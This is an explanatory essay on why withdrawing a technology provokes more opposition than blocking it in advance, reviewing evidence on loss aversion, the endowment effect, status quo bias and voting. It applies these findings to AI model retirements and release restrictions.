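# Why withdrawing a technology meets more resistance than blocking a new one, and what this means for AI restrictions

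## What does it mean to say that taking something away is harder than never allowing it?

A government or company can restrict a technology through a *withdrawal*, which ends or narrows access to something people already use or own, or through an *advance limit*, a rule that stops a product or capability before the public has it. Writers on regulation, consumer choice and the welfare state have argued since at least the 1980s that withdrawals are harder. Their argument is now relevant to artificial intelligence because companies retire models that people use every day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o amid protests, and hold back others before release.

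Snus, a moist oral tobacco, is a rare case in which the same ban would keep a new product out of some countries and take an established one away from another. The European Union banned its sale in 1992. Legislators later kept the ban "to prevent the introduction in the Union (apart from Sweden)" of an addictive and harmful product, as quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Snus*. "Introduction" was accurate for most member states, where hardly anyone used snus. "No one really cared", writes Christopher Snowdon in *The Spectator*. But Swedes had used it for about two hundred years, and around 15 per cent of Swedish men used it when the country was preparing to join. The ban would have taken snus away from them shortly before a referendum on membership that looked close. Sweden joined in 1995 with a permanent exemption, according to European Sources Online.

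The contrast between Sweden and the other countries is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Swedish users could vote on whether their country joined the EU, which gave them bargaining power that the few users elsewhere lacked. Low use in the other countries may also mean that few people there wanted snus, in which case a ban would have mattered little to them whenever it came.

The claim is that withdrawing a product meets more opposition than restricting it before release, when the product and the harm are the same. Opposition here means actions people take, such as complaining, cancelling, lobbying, suing, voting or evading the rule. The comparison is hard to make in practice because products that reach the public have usually proved useful to somebody, while products that regulators refuse never get the chance. The claim leaves open which kind of restriction is wiser.

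Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, gave an early version of the argument. He observed that American law mostly lets old hazards continue until an agency sets a standard for them, but makes new products wait for a licence. He thought Congress preferred this because industries rebel at the cost of changing and consumers dislike losing products they are used to, whereas keeping a new product out looks painless. Consumers lose by that too, but "they don't know it". Huber considered the resulting policy a mistake, since some patients, for instance, went without drugs that other countries had licensed years earlier. If he was right, a lack of protest against an advance limit is poor evidence that the limit does little harm.

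He also describes a legal difficulty. An agency that licenses new products can refuse one because the maker has not shown it to be safe, but an agency that sets standards for existing hazards has to produce the evidence itself. The US Supreme Court held the workplace safety regulator to that burden in a 1980 case about benzene. Withdrawing a product can therefore be harder for officials than refusing a new one, even when no user objects.

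### The vocabulary

A *reference point* is the state against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss, often what they have now. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) point out in *Anomalies* that shops charging more for card payments than for cash call the cash price a discount and never call the card price a surcharge. The customer pays the same under either label, but the word "discount" makes the card price the reference point, so paying by card means missing a gain instead of suffering a loss.

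*Loss aversion* is giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. For example, a loss-averse person is more upset by losing a 20-euro note than pleased by finding one. If v(x) is the value a person puts on gaining x, measured from the reference point, and v(−x) is the negative value of losing it, loss aversion means that −v(−x) is greater than v(x). The *loss-aversion coefficient*, λ, is the ratio −v(−x)/v(x), so λ = 1 means that losses and gains weigh the same.

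In the psychological version of the claim, someone under an advance limit on a product worth x stays at the reference point and misses v(x), while someone who has the product withdrawn falls below that point, to v(−x). If nothing else differed, the withdrawal would weigh λ times as much. But the reference point need not be the present state. Kahneman and his co-authors say that expectations and entitlements also help set it, so customers who have been counting on a product with an announced launch date may experience its cancellation as a loss, even though none of them has used it.

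*Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least a person would take to give something up, and *willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most they would pay to get it. Kahneman and colleagues describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw the auction price rise to $200. The economist drinks a bottle now and then, but will neither sell one nor buy another at $200. The economist's WTA is therefore above $200 and WTP below it, and this gap between the two is called the *endowment effect*.

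Whether WTA or WTP matters depends on who already holds the right. The same paper describes a company that wants to turn the Grand Canyon into a water park. If there is no park yet, researchers can ask people how much they would accept to allow one (WTA). If the company already owns the right to build, researchers have to ask how much people would pay to stop it (WTP). Likewise, WTA is the suitable measure for a user who faces a withdrawal, and WTP for someone who has never had the product.

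*Status quo bias* is preferring an option because it is the existing one. A household shows it by keeping an electricity tariff that it would never pick from a fresh list, even though switching is easy. If switching takes a week of phone calls, staying may be sensible. *Negativity bias* is reacting more strongly to bad information or events than to equally good ones, as when one bad restaurant review deters more diners than one good review attracts. Political scientists use the term more loosely. Jensen et al., for example, apply it to voters' scepticism about change in general.

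The remaining terms come mostly from the study of public benefits, and a free bus pass for pensioners illustrates several of them. *Retrenchment* is cutting or abolishing an existing public benefit, such as the pass. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) makes the central claim that retrenchment is not expansion in reverse. It describes retrenchment as an exercise in *blame avoidance*, which means acting so that voters do not hold one responsible for an unpopular loss. A minister might narrow the pass's hours a little each year, or seek all-party agreement so that no party carries the blame alone. *Policy feedback* is the effect of an existing policy on later politics, including who organises to defend or oppose it. Once the pass exists, bus companies depend on the payments it brings, and pensioners' groups have a specific benefit to protect.

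*Grandfathering* exempts existing owners or users from a new restriction, as when a building code lets an old house keep its wiring until the next renovation. Huber found it throughout American risk law, which regulated chemicals already in significant use before 1973 less strictly than later ones. Grandfathering is politically attractive because it turns what would have been a withdrawal into an advance limit. People who already have the product keep it, and only those who don't yet have it must meet the rule, but the old hazard remains. A *phase-out* still withdraws the product, but in announced steps.

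### Three reasons why users resist

A user who is angry about losing a technology may be loss-averse, have a great deal to lose, or be easy to recruit into opposing the withdrawal. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

The psychological explanation is loss aversion, which would apply even to someone who acquired the product yesterday and has built nothing around it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a slower process in 1897, when he wrote that a thing long enjoyed "cannot be torn away without your resenting the act". Kahneman and colleagues, who quote him, expect loss aversion mainly among people who bought a good to use it, and much less among dealers who hold stock for resale.

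Even without any bias, existing users lose more from a withdrawal than newcomers miss under an advance limit, because they have put time and money into the product and formed habits around it. Suppose a word processor is worth 100 euros to anyone who uses it, and an existing user would also have to spend 60 euros' worth of time converting old files if it disappeared. If that user weighs losses and gains equally, the withdrawal is a loss of 160 euros, while a newcomer under an advance limit misses 100. A user with no files to convert who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains (λ = 1.6) also weighs the withdrawal as a loss of 160 euros. The strength of the two users' complaints does not show why they object, but a free file converter would help only the one with old files.

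Organisation turns a grievance into pressure. Pierson relies on a standard proposition of political science, that people with large and concentrated stakes have reason to act together and tend to belong to networks that keep them informed. Users of a product can find one another, but people who would have liked a product that never appeared mostly cannot, because they do not know that they would have liked it. Ross, writing about the same literature, also separates voters' readiness to punish losses from the power of entrenched interests. A company whose product a regulator blocks is an exception, because it knows what it has lost and can hire lobbyists.

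All three can appear in one dispute. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6, one of the models behind its ChatGPT assistant, on 23 December. In the replies collected in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* (2026), one user compared the retirement to losing a friend. Others protested that transferring documents and settings would not preserve the conversational rhythm they had developed with the model, which is a complaint about lost investment. Users also had a precedent for organising in the #keep4o campaign, which followed the end of GPT-4o. Even here the categories are hard to separate, since a person who feels the loss of a friend may be losing something of real value. The replies come from people who care enough to write, so they show what kinds of grievance exist but not how many users share them.

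### What "restricting AI" covers

An AI restriction can mean at least four things: removing a model, removing a feature, barring a group of users, or stopping the training or release of stronger systems. Whether each one takes something away or blocks it in advance depends on who already had access.

Removing a model that people use is a withdrawal, whatever the motive. Most such removals are routine business decisions. OpenAI generally retires models two generations old to free computing capacity for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

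Removing a feature is a small-scale withdrawal, and the time since launch probably matters a good deal. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes technology companies that put generative AI into every product and then pulled some features within days. Few users can have built much around a feature in that time. Leaving a feature out at launch, by contrast, is an advance limit. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked or diverted sensitive questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It reserved Mythos 5, an unrestricted version of the same underlying model, for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners (AM.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026).

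Limits set before release can provoke resistance too. Fable 5 also launched with hidden restrictions on some research into language models, meant to keep competitors from using it to build rival systems. Users noticed and complained, and within days Anthropic replaced the hidden mechanism with one that notifies the user, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). This counts somewhat against the simple claim that taking something away is harder than never allowing it. But the secrecy was a separate grievance, and Anthropic conceded that it had been wrong not to tell users.

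Restricting a group of users can be both a withdrawal and an advance limit. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 and to limit romantic role-play, among other things, on those accounts (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). A teenager who already used ChatGPT for such role-play loses something, while one who opens an account a year later never has it. Removing an app from a store can also have both effects. When Apple removed the companion chatbot Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026, new users could no longer get it there, but the effect on existing users depends on whether the copies on their phones keep working.

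An order that restricts some users can also lead a company to withdraw a technology from everyone. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

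For the public, stopping stronger AI systems is an advance limit, because people have never had them. Anthropic never intended to make an earlier model, Mythos Preview, generally available, and offered it only to selected organisations through a cybersecurity programme, according to Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). For those organisations, losing it would have been a withdrawal. News reports can blur this distinction. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) uses "pulls" for OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, a model the public had never had. A halt at that stage still leaves the developer with a finished system and the cost of training it. A limit on *frontier development*, the training of AI systems more capable than those now available, would apply before most of that money is spent.

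## How strong are loss aversion and the endowment effect?

Loss aversion and the endowment effect are separate findings, and economists usually connect them with one equation. It comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. The equation gives each outcome x a value v(x), where x is a change from the reference point:

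- v(x) = x^α when x is zero or a gain
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β when x is a loss

The exponents α (for gains) and β (for losses) describe how sensitivity falls as amounts grow. With an exponent below 1, a second 100 euros matters less than the first. The coefficient λ multiplies the value of all losses. If α and β are equal, a loss weighs λ times as much as a gain of the same size. If they differ, this ratio changes with the size of the amounts, which makes λ harder to interpret.

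Tversky and Kahneman put both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With those numbers, a gain of 100 euros has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and a loss of 100 euros has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. A person who might lose 100 euros on a coin toss would therefore want a possible win of about 251 euros, because 251^0.88 is also roughly 129.5. (The full theory also adjusts probabilities, which this example ignores.) Many later papers adopted the figure of 2.25. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that this figure is the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities who could not win or lose money through their answers.

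### From λ to a gap between WTA and WTP

Suppose a good is worth g euros to anyone who gets it for free, each euro counts the same as the last, and a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. For an owner, giving up the good weighs λg, so the least they will accept (WTA) is λg. A buyer gains g but loses the price, which weighs λ times its amount, so the most they will pay (WTP) is g/λ. With g = 6 and λ = 1.5, the owner asks for 9 euros and the buyer offers 4. WTA is above WTP whenever λ is above 1. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, derive the same link between λ and the gap from several more elaborate versions of the theory.

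The buyer's half of this argument assumes that people experience paying as a loss. If they don't, WTP is g, and the ratio of WTA to WTP is λ instead of λ². Either way, the theory predicts that more loss-averse people will show a larger gap.

### The mug markets

The best-known evidence for the gap comes from *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students first traded tokens redeemable for cash at a value that varied by student. The experimenters then gave every second student a university coffee mug that sold for $6 in the bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. The students did this four times, knowing that one randomly chosen round would count.

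Since chance decided who received a mug, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, or 11 per round, but the four rounds produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 at first and $2.25 after that. When the students traded tokens earlier, they made 12, 11 and 10 trades, against an expected 11 per round. They therefore seem to have understood the rules, and the effort of trading can't have put them off.

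One objection was that students might have misstated their values to move the price. In another experiment, with 59 students, the experimenters drew the price at random and told everyone so. The median seller still wanted $5.75, while the median buyer offered $2.25.

A further experiment added a third group to see whether the gap came from reluctance to sell or reluctance to pay. These "choosers" had no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers would also end up with one or the other, but they already held the mug. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Buyers valued the mug almost as much as choosers did, so reluctance to pay seems to have contributed little to the gap. If so, dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a λ of about 2.3 for mugs. But in a repeat with price tags left on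 the mugs, the medians were $2.00 for buyers and $3.50 for choosers, so reluctance to pay may have played some part.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Knetsch that involved no money. Of the students who could choose between a mug and a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56 per cent took the mug. In a class that had already received mugs, 89 per cent of the students kept them when offered the chocolate in exchange. In a class that had received the chocolate, only 10 per cent swapped it for a mug.

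The students had owned these things for only minutes, too briefly to build habits around them, so something other than lost investment must have produced the gap. This makes the experiments useful for explaining withdrawals. Kahneman and colleagues also had the impression from informal pilots that the effect was weaker when people had only a right to receive a good later. If so, people would be less attached to a promised product than to one they already have. The researchers also expected owners to show no reluctance to sell if they could easily buy a perfect substitute for less. Withdrawing a product should then provoke little resistance of this kind if an identical one remains on sale elsewhere.

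### The status quo experiments

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, mostly in business schools, a questionnaire with several versions of each decision. In one problem, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. One version described the inheritance as cash. In the others, much of it was already in one of the four investments, and students read that the taxes and fees for changing it were insignificant.

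When the inheritance was cash, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. The share rose to 47 per cent when the great-uncle had already invested in the bonds, and fell to 21 per cent when he had invested in something else. The groups were small (19 students saw the version with existing bonds), but most of the other options showed a similar pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and estimated that if a quarter of people would normally choose an option in a four-way decision, about 38 per cent would choose it if it were the existing one. Options that few people otherwise wanted gained the most in proportion.

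Another of their questions comes close to comparing an advance limit with a withdrawal. Students played the head of a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, more convenient one, with the new landlord covering the moving costs. Those who started in the old building said how much extra rent they would pay for the new one, and those who started in the new building said how large a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. On a common base, the first group would pay about 10 per cent extra on average, while the second wanted a cut of about 22 per cent, roughly twice as much.

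The effect also appeared when students made a public decision. Acting as water commissioners in a drought, they divided water between a town and its farmers after reading how the previous commissioner had divided it. The old allocation influenced theirs but didn't fully determine it. Students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if it had received 100,000 before, and 200,000 if it had received 300,000.

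All these decisions were hypothetical, but that matters less because most of the results tested again have replicated. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the scenarios with about 600 American participants recruited online and report strong support for a status quo preference in three of them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the preference to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have habits and commitments. They may be right, but some of these are ordinary reasons for staying put, so a stronger preference in real life would not necessarily be a stronger bias.

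### Estimates of λ

The estimate of λ now rests on far more than 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) covers 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the mean λ at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. That range excludes both 1 and the traditional estimate of 2.25.

Other reviews found lower loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) found an average of 1.31, and Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), who looked only at consumers choosing between brands, found 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. For each estimate, the last column of the table shows how much a person would need to be able to win to accept a coin toss that could lose them 100 euros. All rows use an exponent of 0.88.

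| Source | Evidence | λ | Win needed (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 students | 2.25 | 251 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates, 150 articles | 1.955 | 214 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates, 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 to 1.73 | 157 to 186 |
| Walasek and co-authors | 19 estimates, 17 articles | 1.31 | 136 |

Walasek and his co-authors selected and analysed studies differently from Brown and colleagues. Walasek's team used only published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only if the raw data were available. They then discarded the original estimates and fitted one model, with equal curvature for gains and losses, to every dataset. Brown and colleagues included field data and surveys as well as experiments, and mostly took λ as each article reported it, whichever model the article used. The estimates in Walasek's smaller review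 are therefore easier to compare with one another, but they come from a narrow range of studies. Brown's review covers a wider range, but its results depend on the modelling choices made in 150 articles. It isn't clear how much of the gap between the two reviews' results comes from the selection of studies and how much from the new calculations.

Selective publication could also have inflated the higher figure, since researchers expect λ to be above 1 and may not publish results that contradict this. Estimates from unpublished papers in the sample were about 0.28 lower, at roughly 1.7, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

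The mean can also overstate how loss-averse a typical person is. In 85 cases, researchers measured λ for each participant and reported both the mean and the median. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians only 1.71, because a few people with very high values pulled the means up. The gambling data can't establish whether attitudes towards losing a product are similarly uneven. If they are, a withdrawal might upset most users mildly and a few severely, and the angriest protesters would not be representative of users as a whole.

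These estimates also do not measure attachment to products directly. Brown and colleagues excluded studies that measured only WTA and WTP, because most of those studies were not designed to estimate λ. Of the studies they included, 83 per cent used money as the reward, and about half recruited participants from universities.

### Do most people dislike losses more?

The reliance on students matters. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 American adults in representative samples and found that about half were *loss tolerant*, meaning that they gave a loss less weight than an equal gain (λ below 1).

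The simplest test offered a coin toss in which people would win $10 or lose $12. Someone who values money linearly should accept only if λ, the weight they give losses relative to gains, is below 10/12, or about 0.83. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, 60 per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Eighty-seven respondents to an expert survey had predicted the student figure almost exactly, but they had expected only 30 per cent of the public to accept.

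A taste for gambling doesn't explain the result, because only 39 per cent of the public chose an even chance of $15 or nothing over a sure $5.90. People were cautious about gains and became bolder when a loss was possible. Chapman and colleagues also concluded that neither inattention nor the limit on how much participants could really lose in the survey accounted for the pattern. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability, which helps explain why university laboratories found so much of it.

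They also suggest why earlier methods might have missed loss tolerance. One general-population study, which found a median λ of 2.38, offered participants 56 lotteries. None of the lotteries lost money on average, so nobody could show strong loss tolerance. Other methods present the gamble as a change from a safe status quo, so people who merely prefer to leave things as they are look loss-averse.

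Chapman and colleagues don't think their findings refute prospect theory, which can accommodate any value of λ. A $12 bet is also very different from losing a medicine or a tool used at work, and loss-tolerant people might still fight to keep those. But the findings undermine the common premise that nearly everyone feels a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain.

### What causes the endowment effect?

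If loss aversion causes the gap between WTA and WTP, the most loss-averse people should show the largest gaps. Chapman and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2023 paper, using four surveys with a total of 4,000 American adults. Each person bought and sold tickets for lotteries, such as an even chance of 10,000 points (about $10) or nothing. Because the tickets were for lotteries, the gap and λ both concerned money. If the surveys had used mugs, finding no link between the two might only have shown that people feel differently about losing mugs and losing dollars.

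Participants showed a clear endowment effect. On average, they asked for 90 per cent of a ticket's expected value to sell it (WTA) and offered 68 per cent to buy one (WTP). About 58 per cent of participants asked for more than they offered, 12 per cent gave the same figure for both, and 30 per cent offered more than they asked for. The median person's WTA was only 1.18 times their WTP, well below the ratio in the mug markets.

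But the gap was not larger among more loss-averse people. Two of the three measures of loss aversion had essentially no relation to the gap, and the third had a negative one. What people would pay for a ticket (WTP) was also nearly unrelated to what they would demand to give it up (WTA), with a correlation of about −0.1 after correction for measurement error. If the same holds for products, surveying people before a launch about what they would pay will not identify those who would later object most to a withdrawal.

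Other studies partly conflict with this finding. Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found the predicted link between loss aversion and the endowment effect among students at Brown University, and the 2023 surveys contain hints of it among students and among the top 5 per cent on an intelligence measure. Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found it for a physical object in a non-student sample in Germany. Fehr and Kübler did not find it in a representative German sample using an exchange task. So loss aversion may drive the endowment effect in some people or for some goods, but it can't be the general explanation.

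Doubt about what a thing is worth may also explain the gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose someone thinks an app is worth between 5 and 12 euros a month. If they are cautious, they will pay no more than 5 to get it but want at least 12 to give it up, even if they have no loss aversion (λ = 1). Chapman and colleagues favour a theory of this kind, called cautious utility, as one that fits their data.

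David Gal and Derek Rucker, who study marketing, went further in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), arguing that the evidence does not show losses to be generally more powerful than gains. Gal had earlier proposed that inertia explains the mug results. As Wikipedia's *Endowment effect* summarises the idea, buyers and sellers have no precise value for a mug, so there is a range of prices at which neither has much reason to trade. Simonson and Kivetz replied to the 2018 paper that loss aversion is real but depends on the circumstances of the choice. The chooser experiment supports them to some extent. If inertia held back buyers and sellers equally, the choosers should have valued the mug about midway between the two groups. In the first version they valued it almost the same as the buyers did, which suggests that most of the reluctance came from the owners. The second version, in which the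 buyers also held back, fits the inertia account better.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) raised the more basic doubt that the gap might come from the way experimenters ask people for prices. They explained the pricing procedure at length, gave people paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous. Under those conditions they found no significant gap for mugs. Students in the 1990 experiments traded tokens normally, so simple confusion is unlikely to explain those results, though a student may understand a token with a printed cash value and still be unsure how to price a mug. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) later used a similar procedure and found that a gap remained for lotteries. According to Chapman and colleagues, mean WTA in those data was between 1.11 and 2.19 times mean WTP, while the median ratio ranged from 1 to 1.33. Participants in the 2023 surveys also received extensive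 training and tests of their understanding, and the gap persisted. Procedure evidently affects the size of the endowment effect and may account for much of the gap for mugs, but it doesn't explain all of the effect.

### Reasons to stay put that are not biases

Outside the laboratory, people who defend the status quo often have sound reasons. The most obvious is that switching takes time or money, such as the time spent converting old files. Samuelson and Zeckhauser removed this reason from their questions by having landlords pay for the move and by making fees trivial, but when a technology is actually withdrawn, users often have to spend the time or money themselves.

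Learned skill is a less visible reason to prefer what one already has. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move for a lignite mine. The government offered to rebuild it nearby at public expense and proposed scores of layouts, but the townspeople chose one extraordinarily like the old winding plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser count this as status quo bias, but residents who have spent decades learning a street plan lose something useful if it changes, even when a newcomer would find a grid easier. Kahneman and colleagues accept that skill and sentiment could explain attachment to long-held goods, which is why they stressed that the endowment effect in their experiments appeared as soon as people received the goods.

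Doubt about the replacement can justify staying too. Suppose a program reliably saves its user 10 hours a month. The vendor says a replacement will save 12, but the user thinks it is equally likely to save only 6. The expected saving is 9 hours, so keeping the old version is the better choice even for someone with no loss aversion. The risk would be small if the user could try the new version and go back. A withdrawal removes that option, which may be why people object to it even when the replacement eventually proves better.

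New Coke shows how hard it is to separate these motives. Coca-Cola replaced its old formula in the 1980s after drinkers, including loyal ones, preferred the new taste by a wide margin in blind tests. By the time Samuelson and Zeckhauser were writing, the old version was back on sale and outselling the new one three to one. They blame the company for overlooking status quo bias. That is plausible, since switching colas requires no learning. But some drinkers may have been loyal to qualities of the old Coke that a blind taste test doesn't measure.

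These explanations make different predictions. Attachment that comes from ownership alone should be present on the first day. Resistance that comes from learned skill should grow with use and be weaker among people who barely use the product. Doubt about a replacement should shrink once people have tried it. A regulator or company could look for these patterns before deciding how to carry out a withdrawal. The patterns may be hard to tell apart, though, because users with strong attachments may also use the product most.

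### What a political argument can use

The safest claim is that, on average, people ask for more to give up a thing than similar people would pay to get it. This can happen even when they haven't used it for long or formed habits that are hard to change. It reasonably supports the argument that existing users will value a product more than people who never had it. There is also reasonable evidence that an existing rule or allocation gains some support just by being in place, as the water commissioners showed.

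The evidence doesn't justify using a multiplier to predict how much more the public would object to a withdrawal than to an advance limit. Doubling the estimated objection, for example, applies a number from money gambles to a different kind of decision. The ratio for lottery tickets was far smaller than the one for mugs, and nobody knows where a search engine or a chatbot would fall. Naming loss aversion as the cause is also risky. If users keep the old product because they are unsure what the replacement is worth, a long trial could win many of them over. Loss aversion alone gives less reason to expect that, since users would still count the old product as lost.

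The experiments also leave out compulsion. Every mug owner could refuse to sell, whereas a withdrawal happens whether the user agrees or not. Kahneman and colleagues note that people sometimes demand extraordinary sums to accept the loss of a public good, perhaps because they regard the transaction as illegitimate. Resentment at being overruled could therefore make a withdrawal more contentious than we would expect from any price gap. But stating a high price on a form takes far less effort than opposing a government or company. Evidence from politics is needed to tell whether people who feel a loss strongly go on to act on it, for instance by voting against those responsible.

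## Do voters punish losses more than they reward gains?

Loss aversion affects policy only if it affects how people vote. *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) shows how this could happen. In its model, a higher level of a policy brings every voter more benefits and more costs, as when extra spending on buses improves the service and raises taxes. Voters judge any change against the current level, and loss-averse voters give extra weight to the added costs of an increase and to the lost benefits of a cut.

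Suppose one more unit of the policy brings a voter a benefit of b and a cost of c, and losses weigh λ times as much as gains. The voter then

- backs an increase only if b is greater than λc
- backs a cut only if c is greater than λb.

If λ = 1, everyone wants a change except people for whom b and c are exactly equal. If λ = 2, a voter backs an increase only when b/c is above 2 and a cut only when b/c is below 0.5. Everyone in between wants no change. (Alesina and Passarelli use λ for the extra weight alone, so λ = 2 here corresponds to λ = 1 in their paper.)

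By the same arithmetic, a voter can support blocking a product before it goes on sale but oppose withdrawing it afterwards. For example, a product might bring a voter 10 euros' worth of benefit and 8 euros' worth of harm, perhaps through pollution. If it isn't yet on sale, allowing it means gaining 10 and losing 8, which weighs 16 when λ = 2, so the voter supports blocking it. If it is already on sale, banning it means gaining 8 and losing 10, which weighs 20, so the same voter opposes the ban. But if the benefit were 30 euros, the voter would want the product on sale in both cases. Loss aversion makes the voter's position depend on whether the product is already on sale only when benefits and harms are fairly close.

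### From one voter to a majority

In the simplest version of the model, two candidates who care only about winning both adopt the position of the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. If the median voter is among those who want no change, the policy stays as it is, and a small shift in opinion won't change it.

When the policy does change, the starting point still affects the result. Suppose a town spends p million euros on buses. Another million costs each voter 1 and brings a benefit of t/p, where t is higher for people who value buses more. The median voter has t = 10 and, without loss aversion, would choose to spend 10 million whatever the town spends now. Suppose instead that losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2). If the town spends 1 million, the median voter backs increases only until the extra benefit falls to twice the cost, at 5 million. If the town spends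 40 million, the same voter backs cuts only until the lost benefit rises to half the saving, at 20 million. Alesina and Passarelli call this effect *entrenchment*.

They also predict that a policy will gain supporters once it is in place. Before the town raises its spending from 1 million to 5 million, the half of the electorate with t below 10 would prefer to spend less than 5 million. Once 5 million is the reference point, only people with t below 2.5 want a cut. The increase barely passed, but a comfortable majority now opposes reversing it.

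Alesina and Passarelli give the example of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare. When Congress passed it in 2010, many polls found more opponents than supporters. A majority favoured it for the first time in January 2017, just as Donald Trump took office promising to repeal it, and several repeal attempts failed. Alesina and Passarelli suggest that Americans had got used to the law. But people also had nearly seven years to learn what it did for them, and the threat of repeal may have made them think harder about what they could lose.

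The model gives every voter the same λ, which doesn't fit well with the surveys in which about half of Americans weighed losses less than equal gains. A voter with λ = 0.8 whose benefits and costs are equal would support either an increase or a cut. If many voters are like that, the group that wants no change could be much smaller than in the model.

### Resistance without loss aversion

The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik offered a rival explanation in 1991. As Alesina and Passarelli (2015) summarise it in the working-paper version of *Loss Aversion in Politics*, voters can reject a reform that would benefit most of them because the deciding voters don't know whether they will gain and think they probably won't.

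For example, suppose 40 of 100 voters know that a reform will bring each of them 100 euros. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 100 euros and 40 will lose 100, but nobody knows who. Each of these 60 therefore expects to lose about 33 euros and votes against the reform. It fails by 60 to 40, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it. If the government introduces it anyway and everyone learns whether they gained or lost, the 60 who gained will want to keep it. Opinion reverses, as it did over Obamacare, even though these voters weigh gains and losses equally.

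New products create the same uncertainty. People who don't yet know they would like a product may accept a limit set before its release, but once they have benefited from the product, they have a reason to oppose its withdrawal. To separate this explanation from loss aversion, a researcher would need a case in which people knew from the start how the product would affect them. If they still defended it more strongly once they had it, uncertainty couldn't be the reason.

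### Evidence from elections

Early studies of American politics found that voters punished bad economic news more than they rewarded good news. *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* (Owen 2008) reviews two of them. John Mueller found in 1971 that unemployment affected a president's approval only when unemployment was higher than at the start of the term. Howard Bloom and Douglas Price studied 37 federal elections from the late nineteenth century to 1970 and found that the president's party lost votes when incomes fell, but that rising incomes had no clear effect.

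Later work found similar patterns elsewhere. *Negative voters?* (Lockwood and Rockey, 2020) reports that Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam estimated support for the Danish government to be about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one. It also presents data on elections for US state governors. The governing party's vote share was markedly lower in counties where unemployment had risen over the previous two years, while falling unemployment was at best weakly linked to the result.

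Two well-known survey studies, by Roderick Kiewiet in 1983 and Michael Lewis-Beck in 1988, did not find that voters punish losses more than they reward gains. Owen doubts that these studies settle the question, because they relied on people's descriptions of the economy. A government's supporters may describe a bad economy as better than it is, which could hide an asymmetry in how voters respond to real conditions.

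Owen's experiment suggests another cause of the asymmetry. He asked 1,018 Princeton undergraduates to rate hypothetical politicians after reading, for instance, how unemployment or school class sizes had changed during their term. The students reacted more strongly when things got worse than when they improved by the same amount. Owen attributes this mainly to the students' expectation that things would improve, rather than to any extra weight on bad news. Suppose a voter expects taxes to fall by $500. A cut of $1,000 is $500 better than expected, while a rise of $1,000 is $1,500 worse. The voter will react three times as strongly to the rise even if they weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1).

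This weakens the case for loss aversion, but it fits the earlier point that people counting on a product may experience its cancellation as a loss.

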